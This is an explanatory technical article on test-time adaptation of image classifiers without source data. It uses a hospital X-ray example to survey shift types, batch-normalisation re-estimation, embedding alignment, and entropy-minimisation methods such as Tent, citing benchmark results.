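# Test-time adaptation without access to the training pipeline or data

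## What can be observed and changed after deployment

Test-time adaptation corrects a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. It addresses distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, which usually reduces accuracy. Research under this name began to grow rapidly around 2020, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers. Image classification is still the most common test case.

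Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that labels chest X-rays as healthy or diseased. The vendor trained it on images from other hospitals, and the buyer's scanner produces images with different contrast and noise texture. Accuracy drops, but hospital staff can't tell by how much because confirmed diagnoses come weeks later or not at all. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) includes differing imaging devices among its opening examples of distribution shift.

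The hospital has the source model (the trained model as the vendor delivered it) and the test stream (the unlabelled images in their order of arrival). It does not have the source data (the labelled images used to train the model) or the training code. This situation is common. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which named the setting "fully test-time adaptation", notes that vendors withhold source data because of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that even when the data is available, processing it again during use may take too much computation.

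### Kinds of shift

Write p(x, y) for the probability of an image x occurring together with its true label y. This joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first factorization, p(x) describes which images appear, and p(y|x) describes how the label depends on the image. In the second, p(y) gives the frequency of each class, and p(x|y) describes what images in each class look like. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

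Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x). With the new scanner, for example, the images look different but the signs of disease mean the same thing. A model can still fail under this shift because it only approximates p(y|x), and the approximation is good where the source data were dense but may be poor elsewhere. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller et al., 2022) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the true boundary between two classes is a sine wave and the classifier is a straight line. The line fits well where the training points lay and badly outside that range.

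Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x|y). *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, then used for screening in a region where the disease is common. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of each class is now proportional to the old probability multiplied by the ratio of new to old class frequency. Suppose the correct probability of disease for an image was 40% under the balanced training mix. If 80% of the people screened are ill, the odds increase fourfold and the correct probability for the same image is about 73%. A model that still outputs 40% would classify a patient who is probably ill as healthy, even though it interpreted the image correctly.

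Concept shift changes p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. In Maharana and colleagues' example, road-surface features that mean "safe" on a dry road mean "unsafe" on a wet one. Xiao and Snoek mention a change of annotation method. For the hospital, it could be a new guideline that moves the line between healthy and diseased, so that some images like last month's now have a different correct label.

The test stream contains only x. Under these definitions, pure concept shift does not change p(x), so an operator cannot detect it from the stream. Covariate and label shift both change p(x), but the operator may not be able to tell which one occurred, because p(x) is the sum over classes of p(y) p(x|y) and a change in either factor can alter it. For example, a rise in hazy images could mean a worse scanner or more pneumonia.

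The literature describes two further kinds of shift. In conditional shift, the class frequencies stay the same but the make-up of a class changes, as when "car" meant mostly sedans in training and means trucks in use. Semantic shift introduces classes that were not in the training data. The terms are not entirely settled. For example, Boudiaf and colleagues start from the covariate-shift assumption and then treat a change in class frequencies as one of its two forms.

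Xiao and Snoek find that most methods address only covariate shift, and Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to it. But in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that covariate and label shift often occur together. This would happen at a hospital whose scanner and patients both differ from those in the vendor's data.

### What each setting requires

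Several research fields deal with shift, and the practical difference between them is what each one needs to have in hand. (Papers usually call the new distribution the "target".)

| Setting | Data needed to adapt | Demand on the original training | When predictions come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled target data | None | After retraining |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data together | The adaptation is itself a training run | After training |
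| Offline source-free adaptation | The whole unlabelled target set, for several passes | None for some methods, special training for others | After the last pass |
| Test-time training | The test stream | An auxiliary task built in from the start | During use |
| Fully test-time adaptation | The test stream | None | During use |

Test-time training, despite its name, begins during source training. In the original version, the network has a shared encoder that feeds two output heads. During source training, one head learns the real task and the other learns to predict which of four angles an image has been rotated by. After deployment, the operator's software rotates each incoming image by a known angle, so it can compute the second head's error without a human label. The gradient of that error updates the encoder, and the task head then makes its prediction from the updated features. A model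 bought without the second head cannot be adapted this way, because adding the head requires the source data.

Offline methods can have a similar requirement. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) observe in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* that SHOT, a well-known source-free method, requires a source model trained with label smoothing (softened training targets) and a weight-normalisation layer. SHOT therefore does not work with every off-the-shelf model.

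Fully test-time adaptation has fewer requirements. Tent updates a small set of weights by minimising entropy, which makes the predicted probabilities more concentrated. The model must still be trained for the task beforehand and output probabilities, and the operator must be able to compute its gradients.

How much the missing source data matters depends on the shift. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues trained a digit classifier on photographs of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits, where it misclassified 18.2% of images. A domain-adaptation method with access to both datasets reduced the error to 11.1%. Tent, without the source data, reached 10.0% after one pass and 8.2% after ten, though the best method with source data still did much better, at 0.6%. In the opposite direction, from clean handwriting to cluttered street photographs, the unadapted model misclassified 71.3% of images.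 The same domain-adaptation method reduced that to 38.7%, while Tent raised it to 79.8%. These are small networks from 2020, but the results show that source data can matter a good deal when the source model is wrong on most images before adaptation.

Xiao and Snoek classify methods by how much they ask of the original training. Their survey first sorts by what a method adapts:

- the model's weights, by gradient steps on a loss that needs no labels;
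- the "inference", where the method computes some parameters directly from the incoming data, for example by rebuilding the final classifier from class averages;
- the normalisation statistics, the means and variances by which a network rescales its internal features;
- the sample itself, which a generative model redraws to resemble source data;
- the prompt, an extra input to a large pretrained model.

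Preparation-agnostic methods leave source training unchanged and adapt the model only at test time. They include methods that update weights by entropy minimisation, pseudo-labels (the model's own predictions, treated as true) or feature alignment. They also include most methods that re-estimate normalisation statistics, most prompt methods, and a few inference methods such as T3A, which, as test data arrive, adjusts a classifier built from class prototypes.

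A second class, training preparation, changes how the source model is produced. It includes test-time training and most inference methods, which need an additional trained module to produce the parameters. It also includes the sample-adaptation methods that need a generative model of the source data, and some normalisation methods, which use an added training stage to learn how to mix old and new statistics.

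In training-and-data preparation, the most extensive kind, the developer also rearranges the training data to imitate shifts and practises adapting the model to them. This is often done by meta-learning, or training a model so that later updates work well, and it usually takes source data from several distributions. It can help, but the vendor decides whether to do it. A hospital with a finished model can use only preparation-agnostic methods.

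### Access and timing

Even a preparation-agnostic method needs some access to the model. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the operator has the architecture and all the weights and can compute gradients. Grey-box access exposes internal features or tokens but not the full computation. With black-box access, the user can only submit an image and receive class probabilities, and knows nothing about the model's weights or training data. The same X-ray classifier could be supplied as a file of weights (white-box), a sealed program that also outputs its feature vectors (grey-box), or a paid web service (black-box). Each extra query to the web service costs money and takes time, which influences the design of methods for API-only models.

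Tent is a white-box method. Zhang and colleagues classify T3A as grey-box and LAME, the output correction that Boudiaf and colleagues proposed, as black-box. Calling LAME black-box is slightly generous. Niu and colleagues describe it as giving similar labels to images with similar features, but a strict black-box interface returns no features, so the user would have to get them from another network.

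Even with access to the weights, a device may not have enough memory to update them. Computing gradients means storing intermediate results from every layer. Niu and colleagues cite 5,165 MB of memory for Tent on ViT-Base, a mid-sized image transformer, against 832 MB for running the same model without adaptation. This can rule out gradients on a small device or with a model compressed to low-precision numbers, which is one reason for the recent interest in methods that only run the model forwards.

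The other practical choice is when to adapt. Liang and colleagues describe the options for a stream of data that arrives in batches. Offline adaptation collects all the batches and goes over them several times before predicting. Per-batch adaptation fits the source model to one batch, predicts for that batch, and starts again from the source model for the next. When each batch is a single image, this is per-sample adaptation. Online adaptation uses each batch once and carries what it has learned into the next.

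Per-sample adaptation treats each image independently, so it can handle a stream in which every image has a different fault, but it doesn't improve as more images arrive from the same scanner. Per-batch methods get better estimates but assume that the images in a batch share a distribution. Online methods can use information from all earlier images, but errors made on those images can also affect later adaptation.

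Niu and colleagues usefully distinguish how much data an update is based on from how long the update lasts. Tent computes its updates from batches, and the operator can keep the result indefinitely or discard it at any point. MEMO, another gradient method, updates the weights from several altered copies of a single image and commonly restores the source weights before the next image, which is called a reset. Many experiments reset the model before each new kind of shift. This assumes that somebody knows when the shift changes, but nothing in the hospital's stream indicates that a technician has recalibrated the scanner. Without resets, the setting becomes continual test-time adaptation. Maharana and colleagues name its two main dangers: error accumulation, where early wrong predictions feed later updates, and catastrophic forgetting, where the model loses abilities it had on delivery.

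The order of the stream also matters. Benchmarks often shuffle their images, but consecutive frames from a car's camera show the same few objects, and a morning screening list may contain hardly any disease. Such batches are biased samples of the data. Maharana and colleagues describe test protocols that imitate this by controlling how far a single class dominates each batch. They also describe protocols in which conditions change gradually, return after an absence, or switch at irregular intervals. A method that does well on a shuffled stream with long, even stretches of one condition may fail on these.

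Researchers have recently begun to treat test-time adaptation as part of a broader category. Niu and colleagues use "test-time learning" for any scheme in which a deployed system changes a writable state (weights, statistics, prompts or an external memory) based on what it receives in use, and then works from the changed state. Test-time adaptation is the special case that aims for robustness to shift. They distinguish test-time learning from "test-time scaling", which uses more computation on a question, by sampling many answers, searching or calling tools, and usually leaves no lasting change. The two can be combined, for instance when a majority vote over many sampled answers supplies the pseudo-label for a weight update. Their definition of test-time learning excludes the working memory that a language model fills as it reads a text, which they count as ordinary inference. It also excludes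 saving the stream for later retraining, because this doesn't improve the active system.

### ImageNet-C and corruption severity

Much of the evidence about adaptation comes from one benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The paper also introduces CIFAR-10-C, a smaller counterpart built from a ten-class dataset, and four spare corruption types for further experiments. Networks are supposed to train on clean images and never on the corruptions.

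The corruption error adds up a model's errors over the five severities of a corruption and divides by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard and easy corruptions count about equally. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruption types. ResNet-50, a standard network with 23.9% error on clean images, scored 76.7, or roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors.

Adaptation papers mostly report plain error or accuracy instead, and they do not all use the same severity levels, so a figure is hard to interpret without its severity level and source model. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues averaged their ImageNet-C results over the severity levels. Zhang and colleagues used only level 5, where the image transformer ViT-B/16 without adaptation had an average accuracy of 55.5%, ranging from 77.7% under changed brightness to 32.6% under changed contrast.

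Level 5 is also a questionable choice for measuring adaptation. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, excludes it because the corruption often hides the object. Adaptation cannot recover information missing from the image, so part of the remaining error at that level cannot be removed by any method. The corrupted sets also reuse the same images and labels, so class frequencies stay the same. ImageNet-C therefore tests something close to the hospital's scanner problem but does not test its change in patients.

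### What "source-free" can leave out

A method that doesn't access the source data during use may still depend on something derived from it, most commonly source statistics, typically the mean and variance of each internal feature over the training images. FOA, which learns a small prompt using only forward passes, keeps the features of incoming images close to these statistics, and most of its stability seems to come from doing so. When Zhang and colleagues ran FOA using entropy alone, as a user with no source information would have to, its average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 fell to 44.9%, more than ten points below the unadapted model, and its accuracy under the contrast corruption fell to 0.6%.

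Niu and colleagues call such methods "source-light". They include EATA, which uses some unlabelled source data to identify which weights are important enough to protect from change. The label does not correspond to the preparation classes. Xiao and Snoek count feature alignment as preparation-agnostic because it leaves the training run unchanged, yet an alignment method often needs source features to align to. A vendor could supply means and variances without releasing any X-rays, but the buyer has to ask for them.

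Some methods have larger dependencies. DDA cleans each incoming image with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step, and that model must be trained on source data. A ready-made one can be downloaded for ImageNet, but there would be none for a vendor's private X-rays unless the vendor made it.

Thresholds raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The continual method of Wang, Fink and colleagues averages predictions over altered copies of an image whenever the source model's confidence falls below a fixed value, which someone has to choose. Alarms with a guaranteed limit on the rate of false warnings usually need a calibration set, a small labelled sample held back from the source distribution. A few hundred such images are easier to obtain than the full training set, but they are still source data. Boudiaf and colleagues note that tuning learning rates and similar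 settings for each situation would also take labelled examples from that situation, and the hospital has none from its new scanner.

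## Re-estimating the model's internal statistics

Batch normalisation, a standard layer in convolutional image classifiers such as ResNet-50, records the mean and variance of each internal feature during training and stores them in the model file. The hospital therefore has these source statistics even if the vendor supplied only the model. One of the simplest forms of test-time adaptation replaces them with the means and variances computed on the test stream.

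### How the correction works

For a feature with value z, a batch-normalisation layer computes

ẑ = (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then applies a learned scale and shift, the parameters that Tent updates. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. In use, the layer switches to the stored values, so that each prediction depends only on its own image. As long as the images resemble the training images, later layers receive features centred near zero with a spread near one.

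Suppose one feature of the X-ray classifier tends to be higher in diseased lungs, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 over the source data. An image with the value 7 is normalized to (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5, well on the diseased side. The new scanner's lower contrast halves the feature, so the same lung now has the value 3.5. Normalizing this with the stored statistics gives (3.5 − 4)/2 = −0.25, slightly on the healthy side. Over the new stream, the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalizing with these statistics gives (3.5 − 2)/1 = 1.5 again. This matches the original normalized value exactly because the scanner only rescaled the feature. A constant offset would also cancel, but a more complicated distortion would not.

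With few test images the new estimates are unreliable. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix them with the stored ones:

μ = N/(N+n) · μ_source + n/(N+n) · μ_test

and likewise for σ². Here n is the number of test images, and N is a setting that treats the source statistics as if they were worth N images. N = 0 means full replacement, and a very large N leaves the model as it was. With N = 16 and 8 test images, the mean in the example becomes 3.33 and the variance 3, so the diseased lung comes out at 0.10. With 64 test images it comes out at 0.87.

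### The 2020 results and their limits

The idea came from domain adaptation, where the AdaBN method had already replaced batch-normalisation statistics without retraining. In 2020 several papers applied it to image corruptions, including *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*.

Schneider and colleagues divided the ImageNet-C images of each corruption and severity into batches, computed the statistics on each batch and then classified it. ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2 when all 50,000 images formed one batch, to 65.0 with batches of eight, and to 71.4 with a single image. The full correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. They tried 25 models, and every model family improved, typically by about 10 points of corruption error. They chose N, the weight given to the training statistics, by scoring the model on the benchmark's four spare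 corruptions, which requires labels. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they also suggest values between 8 and 128, which a user without labels can adopt.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, used full replacement and reached 60.28 with ResNet-50 in batches of 100. When they instead computed the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and froze them for the rest, performance fell only marginally. Under full replacement, the result for one patient's X-ray can change with the other X-rays in the batch. Freezing the statistics removes that dependence, at least until the conditions change again.

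Both groups found cases where the correction fails. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the original ones, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics still suited these images, so replacing them only added noise. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, error barely fell, from 61.1% to 60.9%, because no single mean and variance suits such a mixture. The benefit also vanished for models pretrained on very large datasets. One network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger one got slightly worse. The method therefore helps when many images share one systematic change that was absent from the training data.

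Later work still uses the technique, mostly as one component of larger methods. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that adjusted statistics still performed better overall than fixed source statistics. Since 2020, researchers have also tested the technique on unshuffled streams, where it can fail badly.

### When the batch gives false statistics

Splitting the example feature by class shows what goes wrong. Suppose the source data were half healthy and half diseased, with class averages of 2.4 and 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 within each class. Together these give the stored mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2. The new scanner halves every value, so the class averages become 1.2 and 2.8. The table shows the layer's output for an average image of each class.

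| Images from | Statistics used | Mean | Standard deviation | Average healthy image | Average diseased image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | Stored | 4 | 2 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| New scanner | Stored | 4 | 2 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| New scanner | Large batch, half diseased | 2 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| New scanner | Large batch, 80% diseased | 2.5 | 0.9 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| New scanner | Healthy patients only | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | none in batch |
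| New scanner | Diseased patients only | 2.8 | 0.6 | none in batch | 0 |

In a batch from one class, the mean contains the class signal as well as the scanner's effect, and the layer subtracts both. An average healthy lung and an average diseased lung then both produce an output of zero. The layer also stretches the small differences between healthy patients, so a healthy image with the value 1.8 comes out at +1.0, above the normal output for disease. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that if one class arrives as a long run, even a large batch has statistics that describe the class and not the shift. The row with 80% diseased patients shows a milder form of the same error under label shift.

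A small batch causes a different problem, random error. The mean over n independent images has a standard error of σ/√n. On the new scanner this is 0.1 with 100 images but 0.5 with four, which is large when the class averages lie only 0.8 from the centre. With a single image and a single value per feature, the mean equals the value and the output is always zero. Convolutional layers avoid this because they also average each feature over many positions in the image, which is why Schneider's group could gain anything from one image.

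How well re-estimated statistics work depends on the batch size and the order of the images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that, on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy with re-estimated statistics rose with batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, compared shuffled streams with streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, in batches of 64, a ResNet-18 misclassified 42.3% of images without adaptation. Replacing the statistics cut the error to 21.6% on the shuffled stream but raised it to 73.4% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. Using a moving average of the statistics over batches still gave an error of 63.6% on that second stream. On driving footage with simulated rain, with the frames in their original order, replacing the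 statistics raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%.

### NOTE's answer to correlated streams

One of NOTE's two parts is a modified layer that corrects the stored statistics separately for each image. The layer compares the stored mean with the image's own mean over the L positions of the feature. If the stored statistics were right, the two means should differ by roughly σ/√L, where σ is the stored standard deviation. The layer ignores differences of up to four times that amount and corrects only for the excess. For example, with a stored mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and 64 positions, the tolerance is 4 × 2/8 = 1. The layer therefore keeps the stored mean for an image whose mean is 3.5, but moves it to 3 for an image whose mean is 2. It corrects the variance in the same way. Because the correction doesn't use other images in the batch, a run of images from one class cannot distort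 it directly.

The other part is a memory of 64 past images, which NOTE uses to slowly update the stored statistics and the learned scale and shift. Once the memory is full, a new image replaces a random one from the most common predicted class in memory, unless the new image is predicted to belong to that class too. In that case, it may replace an older image of the same class, with a probability that keeps the sample spread evenly over time. The memory then resembles a shuffled, balanced batch even if the stream does not.

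NOTE had 21.1% error on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, 20.1% on the shuffled one and 10.9% on the rainy driving footage. However, Gong and colleagues put the modified layer into the network during training, and for ImageNet they fine-tuned a finished model on the clean training images for 30 epochs. A buyer without source data cannot do this. The memory does work with ordinary batch normalisation, and on its own it gave 27.5% error on the correlated stream, compared with 42.3% for the unadapted model. But it depends on predicted labels, which are least reliable when the shift is severe. The balancing may not matter much, because with the modified layer in place, a memory that sampled evenly over time and ignored the predictions did almost as well.

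MixNorm, which Maharana and colleagues describe, also reduces the dependence on batches. It estimates statistics for each image and refines them with a moving average of statistics from earlier images.

### Networks without stored batch statistics

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance across the features of a single input. Group normalisation, an option in convolutional networks, does this within groups of channels. Both compute these statistics separately for each input, in training and in use, so the model file contains no means or variances to replace, and the batch's size and mix of classes don't affect the result.

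In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable and failed less often than those with batch normalisation under mixed shifts, small batches and uneven class order. But these layers do not remove the shift. The network's features still change when the images change, and the model file has no record of their original distribution. In Schneider's tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a corruption error of 72.4, lower than the unadapted batch-normalised network's 76.7 but well above the 62.2 that network reached after correction. When the corruptions were shuffled, the group-normalised network did better than the batch-normalised one.

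### Aligning embeddings without gradients

Recent methods extend the correction to these networks using only forward passes. They shift or reshape the embeddings, which are the network's internal feature vectors, and differ mainly in where they get the reference position.

PEA takes it from the source data. Ma, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment*, observed that corruption moves the cloud of embeddings, changes its spread and also rotates it, meaning that the correlations between features change. Before deployment, someone with source data records the mean μ_s and covariance matrix Σ_s after each block of the network. During use, a first pass measures how far each block's mean and variance have moved. A second pass transforms the embeddings F of each block:

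Y = (F − μ_t) Σ_t^(−1/2) Σ_s^(1/2) + μ_s

This replaces the test stream's mean and covariance (μ_t and Σ_t) with the source ones. For the single feature above, it gives (3.5 − 2)/1 × 2 + 4 = 7, the value from the old scanner. PEA then blends Y with F, giving Y full weight in the block that moved most and none in the block that moved least.

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, in batches of 64 and with no resets between corruptions, PEA raised accuracy from 55.5% to 64.5% for ViT-Base and from 27.8% to 42.7% for ResNet-50. Much of this gain depends on estimating the test statistics well. With the transformation alone, ViT-Base dropped to 25.2%. Adding the blending raised it to 52.9%, and it exceeded the unadapted model only when PEA also used a moving average of the test statistics. With that average, PEA also works with small batches. At batch size 4, ResNet-50 still reached 41.7%, compared with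 1.7% under Tent. PEA needs covariances that even a batch-normalised model does not store, so it cannot run on the model alone. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation, though a tenth of the training data was enough to compute the statistics, which take up about 30 MB for ViT-Base.

Adaptive quantile recalibration also needs source statistics. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues record the percentiles of every feature over 10,000 training images. For each test batch, they compute the percentiles again and map each value to the source value at the same percentile, so the batch's 90th percentile becomes the source's 90th percentile. They interpolate for values that fall between percentiles. In an idealised one-layer network, this undoes any distortion that preserves the order of a feature's values, such as a scanner compressing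 bright tones more than dark ones. Matching the mean and variance undoes only rescaling and offsets.

In practice, the extra benefit over plain replacement is small. At severity 3 and batch size 128, a batch-normalised ResNet-50 had 41.6% accuracy without adaptation, 53.1% with replaced statistics and 54.4% with recalibration. The method is more valuable where replacement is impossible. It raised the accuracy of a group-normalised ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 58.1% and that of a fine-tuned ViT-Base from 60.0% to 63.8%, although the group-normalised network got worse on all four types of noise. Small batches are a problem here too, because the highest of 128 values is a poor estimate of the highest of 10,000. Mehrbod and colleagues compensate by averaging the extremes of many small source samples. The method has no protection against a batch from a single class. It would stretch a batch of healthy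 lungs over the whole source range, giving some of them the feature values of diseased ones.

*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski et al., 2025) needs no source statistics. It keeps a running mean of the embeddings that enter the final classifier and subtracts it from each new embedding. This is the right correction if the source embeddings had a mean of zero, because the test mean then equals the shift. The justification for assuming a zero mean is neural collapse, in which each class's embeddings gather around a single point late in training and these points spread out symmetrically. In theory, the points are centred at zero if the classes are balanced, the loss and regularisation are standard, and the network is modelled in a simplified way. For ViT-Base under Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a corrupted image and its clean version was −0.44. Subtracting the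 test mean raised it to 0.49, compared with 0.51 for subtracting the true shift, which requires source data to compute.

With 512 images per corruption, NEO raised ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%, with no measurable increase in time or memory. Nearly half of that average gain came from the contrast corruption, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. On the three types of noise, the gain was under one point. Adapting on a single image raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Adapting on fifty images of one class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by over three points, so the shift must be largely common to all classes. That experiment did not test accuracy on the class that supplied the images, and NEO subtracts that class's own average along with the shift. In a two-class model that receives a long run of healthy patients, this could remove most of the difference that the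 classifier relies on.

A hospital that has only the model can use NEO if it can access the embeddings and the final layer, but it cannot easily check the zero-mean assumption. Hwang and colleagues argue that the assumption has no general reason to hold. Many convolutional networks end in a step that sets negative values to zero, so their embeddings cannot average zero unless they are all zero, and layer normalisation adds a learned offset. Murphy and colleagues tested NEO only on vision transformers. Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, estimates the centre from the model itself. It generates one synthetic image per class that the model classifies with high confidence, then combines the average of the images' embeddings with the geometry of the classifier. OriTTA also works without source data, but it then uses gradients to update the network's weights.

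## Updating weights from the model's own predictions

Re-estimated statistics can undo a shift that moves or rescales whole features, but the weights that combine those features stay as the vendor delivered them. Gradient-based methods also change weights. The hospital has no labels for its new images, so these methods minimise a loss computed from the model's own predictions. These updates require white-box access, and wrong predictions can become part of the training signal.

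### Tent step by step

Tent, the method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, minimises the entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For an X-ray classifier with two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 70/30 prediction 0.61 and a 99/1 prediction 0.06.

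For each batch in the test stream, Tent works as follows:

1. The network classifies the batch. Each batch-normalisation layer uses the batch's own means and variances, then applies its learned scale γ and shift β, so that a normalised feature x̂ becomes γx̂ + β.
2. The software outputs these predictions and computes their average entropy.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of that entropy with respect to every γ and β. All other weights stay fixed.
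4. The optimiser moves each γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and the next batch passes through the updated network.

The model predicts each batch before updating on it, so each image benefits only from earlier batches. Wang's group trained only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the weights. They left the other weights fixed because the weights are the only remaining information about the source data, and changing all of them could make the model diverge from its training.

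On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the unadapted network misclassified 40.8% of images. Re-estimating the statistics alone reduced this to 17.3%, and adding Tent's gradient steps reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from the statistics. The gradient steps contributed more on harder datasets, reducing the error from 42.6% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C and from 49.9% to 44.0% on ImageNet-C averaged over severities. Networks with layer or group normalisation have no batch statistics to replace, so the whole effect comes from the gradient steps.

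### What lower entropy does to a prediction

For the two-class model, let p be the predicted probability of disease and z = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which is positive when the model favours disease and negative when it favours health. The gradient of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves z against this gradient, so a positive z rises and a negative z falls, making each prediction more confident. The gradient's magnitude is zero at a predicted probability of 50%, about 0.18 at 70%, and only 0.05 at 99%.

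If every image had its own z, this would make the model more confident without changing any decision. Decisions change because all images share the same γ and β. Suppose β adds directly to the log-odds, only β can change, and the software keeps updating on the same four X-rays. Patients A, B and C are ill, and D is healthy.

| β | A (ill) | B (ill) | C (ill) | D (healthy) | Correct | Average entropy |
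|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 3 of 4 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | +3.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 | 3 of 4 | 0.38 |
| 4 | +6.0 | +5.5 | +3.8 | +3.0 | 3 of 4 | 0.09 |

At first, A and B push β up more strongly than C and D push it down. As β rises, C crosses to the correct side. But the entropy can still fall, so β keeps rising until D crosses over too. The model then classifies everyone as ill, which makes it useless, although it has the lowest entropy in the table.

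The calculation doesn't use the true labels. If A, B and C were all healthy and the model had misread A and B, β would change in the same way, and the errors on A and B would spread to C and then D. Wang's group justified the method by showing that low-entropy predictions on corrupted images are more often correct. When this pattern doesn't hold, the method can do harm, as it did on the street-number photographs that the digit classifier mostly misread.

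However, Tent can improve accuracy even when it adapts only to images that the model initially misclassified. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, after removing every image that the model initially classified correctly. The removed images made up 45% of the set and had the lowest entropy. Accuracy on separate held-out images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when Tent adapted to all the images. The gain was 7.88 points when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. They argue that entropy minimisation pulls the embeddings of similar images together, which early in the process also brings them closer to the embeddings of clean images. Misclassified images can contribute to that movement.

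### Pseudo-labels

With a hard pseudo-label, the software treats the most probable class as the true label and minimises the cross-entropy loss. In the two-class model, this pushes z in the same direction as entropy minimisation, but with a strength of one minus the probability of the favoured class. When that probability is 51%, the push is 0.49, compared with 0.01 for entropy minimisation. At 99%, it is 0.01, compared with 0.05. Hard pseudo-labels therefore act most strongly on the images the model is least sure about, and implementations often skip predictions below a confidence threshold.

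A soft pseudo-label keeps the probabilities. Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, derived the soft label that suits a given training loss. Many losses have the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − yᵀh

where h is the vector of raw class scores and y is the label, written as a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ exp(h). A large network fits its training data closely, so its scores on a training image lie near the minimum of the loss. At the minimum the gradient ∇f(h) − y is zero, so the label equals ∇f(h), which the software can compute without knowing y. This is the conjugate pseudo-label. Putting it in place of y gives a loss without labels:

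f(h) − ∇f(h)ᵀh

For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the vector of predicted probabilities p, and the loss becomes log Σ exp(h) − Σ p h = −Σ p log p. This is the entropy that Tent minimizes, so Tent is a form of pseudo-labelling. The gradient has to pass through the pseudo-label p as well as the scores h. If p were held fixed, the gradient would be zero because the prediction already matches the label, and the weights would not change.

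Goyal and colleagues came to this derivation from an experiment in which a small neural network learned the best adaptation loss for a CIFAR-10 classifier, using labelled corrupted images. The learned loss gave 12.35% error, against 13.14% for Tent, but it had almost exactly the same shape as entropy computed on rescaled scores, which gave 12.32%. When they trained the source classifier with squared loss instead, the learned loss looked like a negative square, as the formula predicts. So entropy is the natural choice only for a model trained with cross-entropy, and a buyer would have to know which loss the vendor used. The buyer would also need labelled data to tune the rescaling factor. The derivation also assumes that the source weights are still close to good weights for the shifted data.

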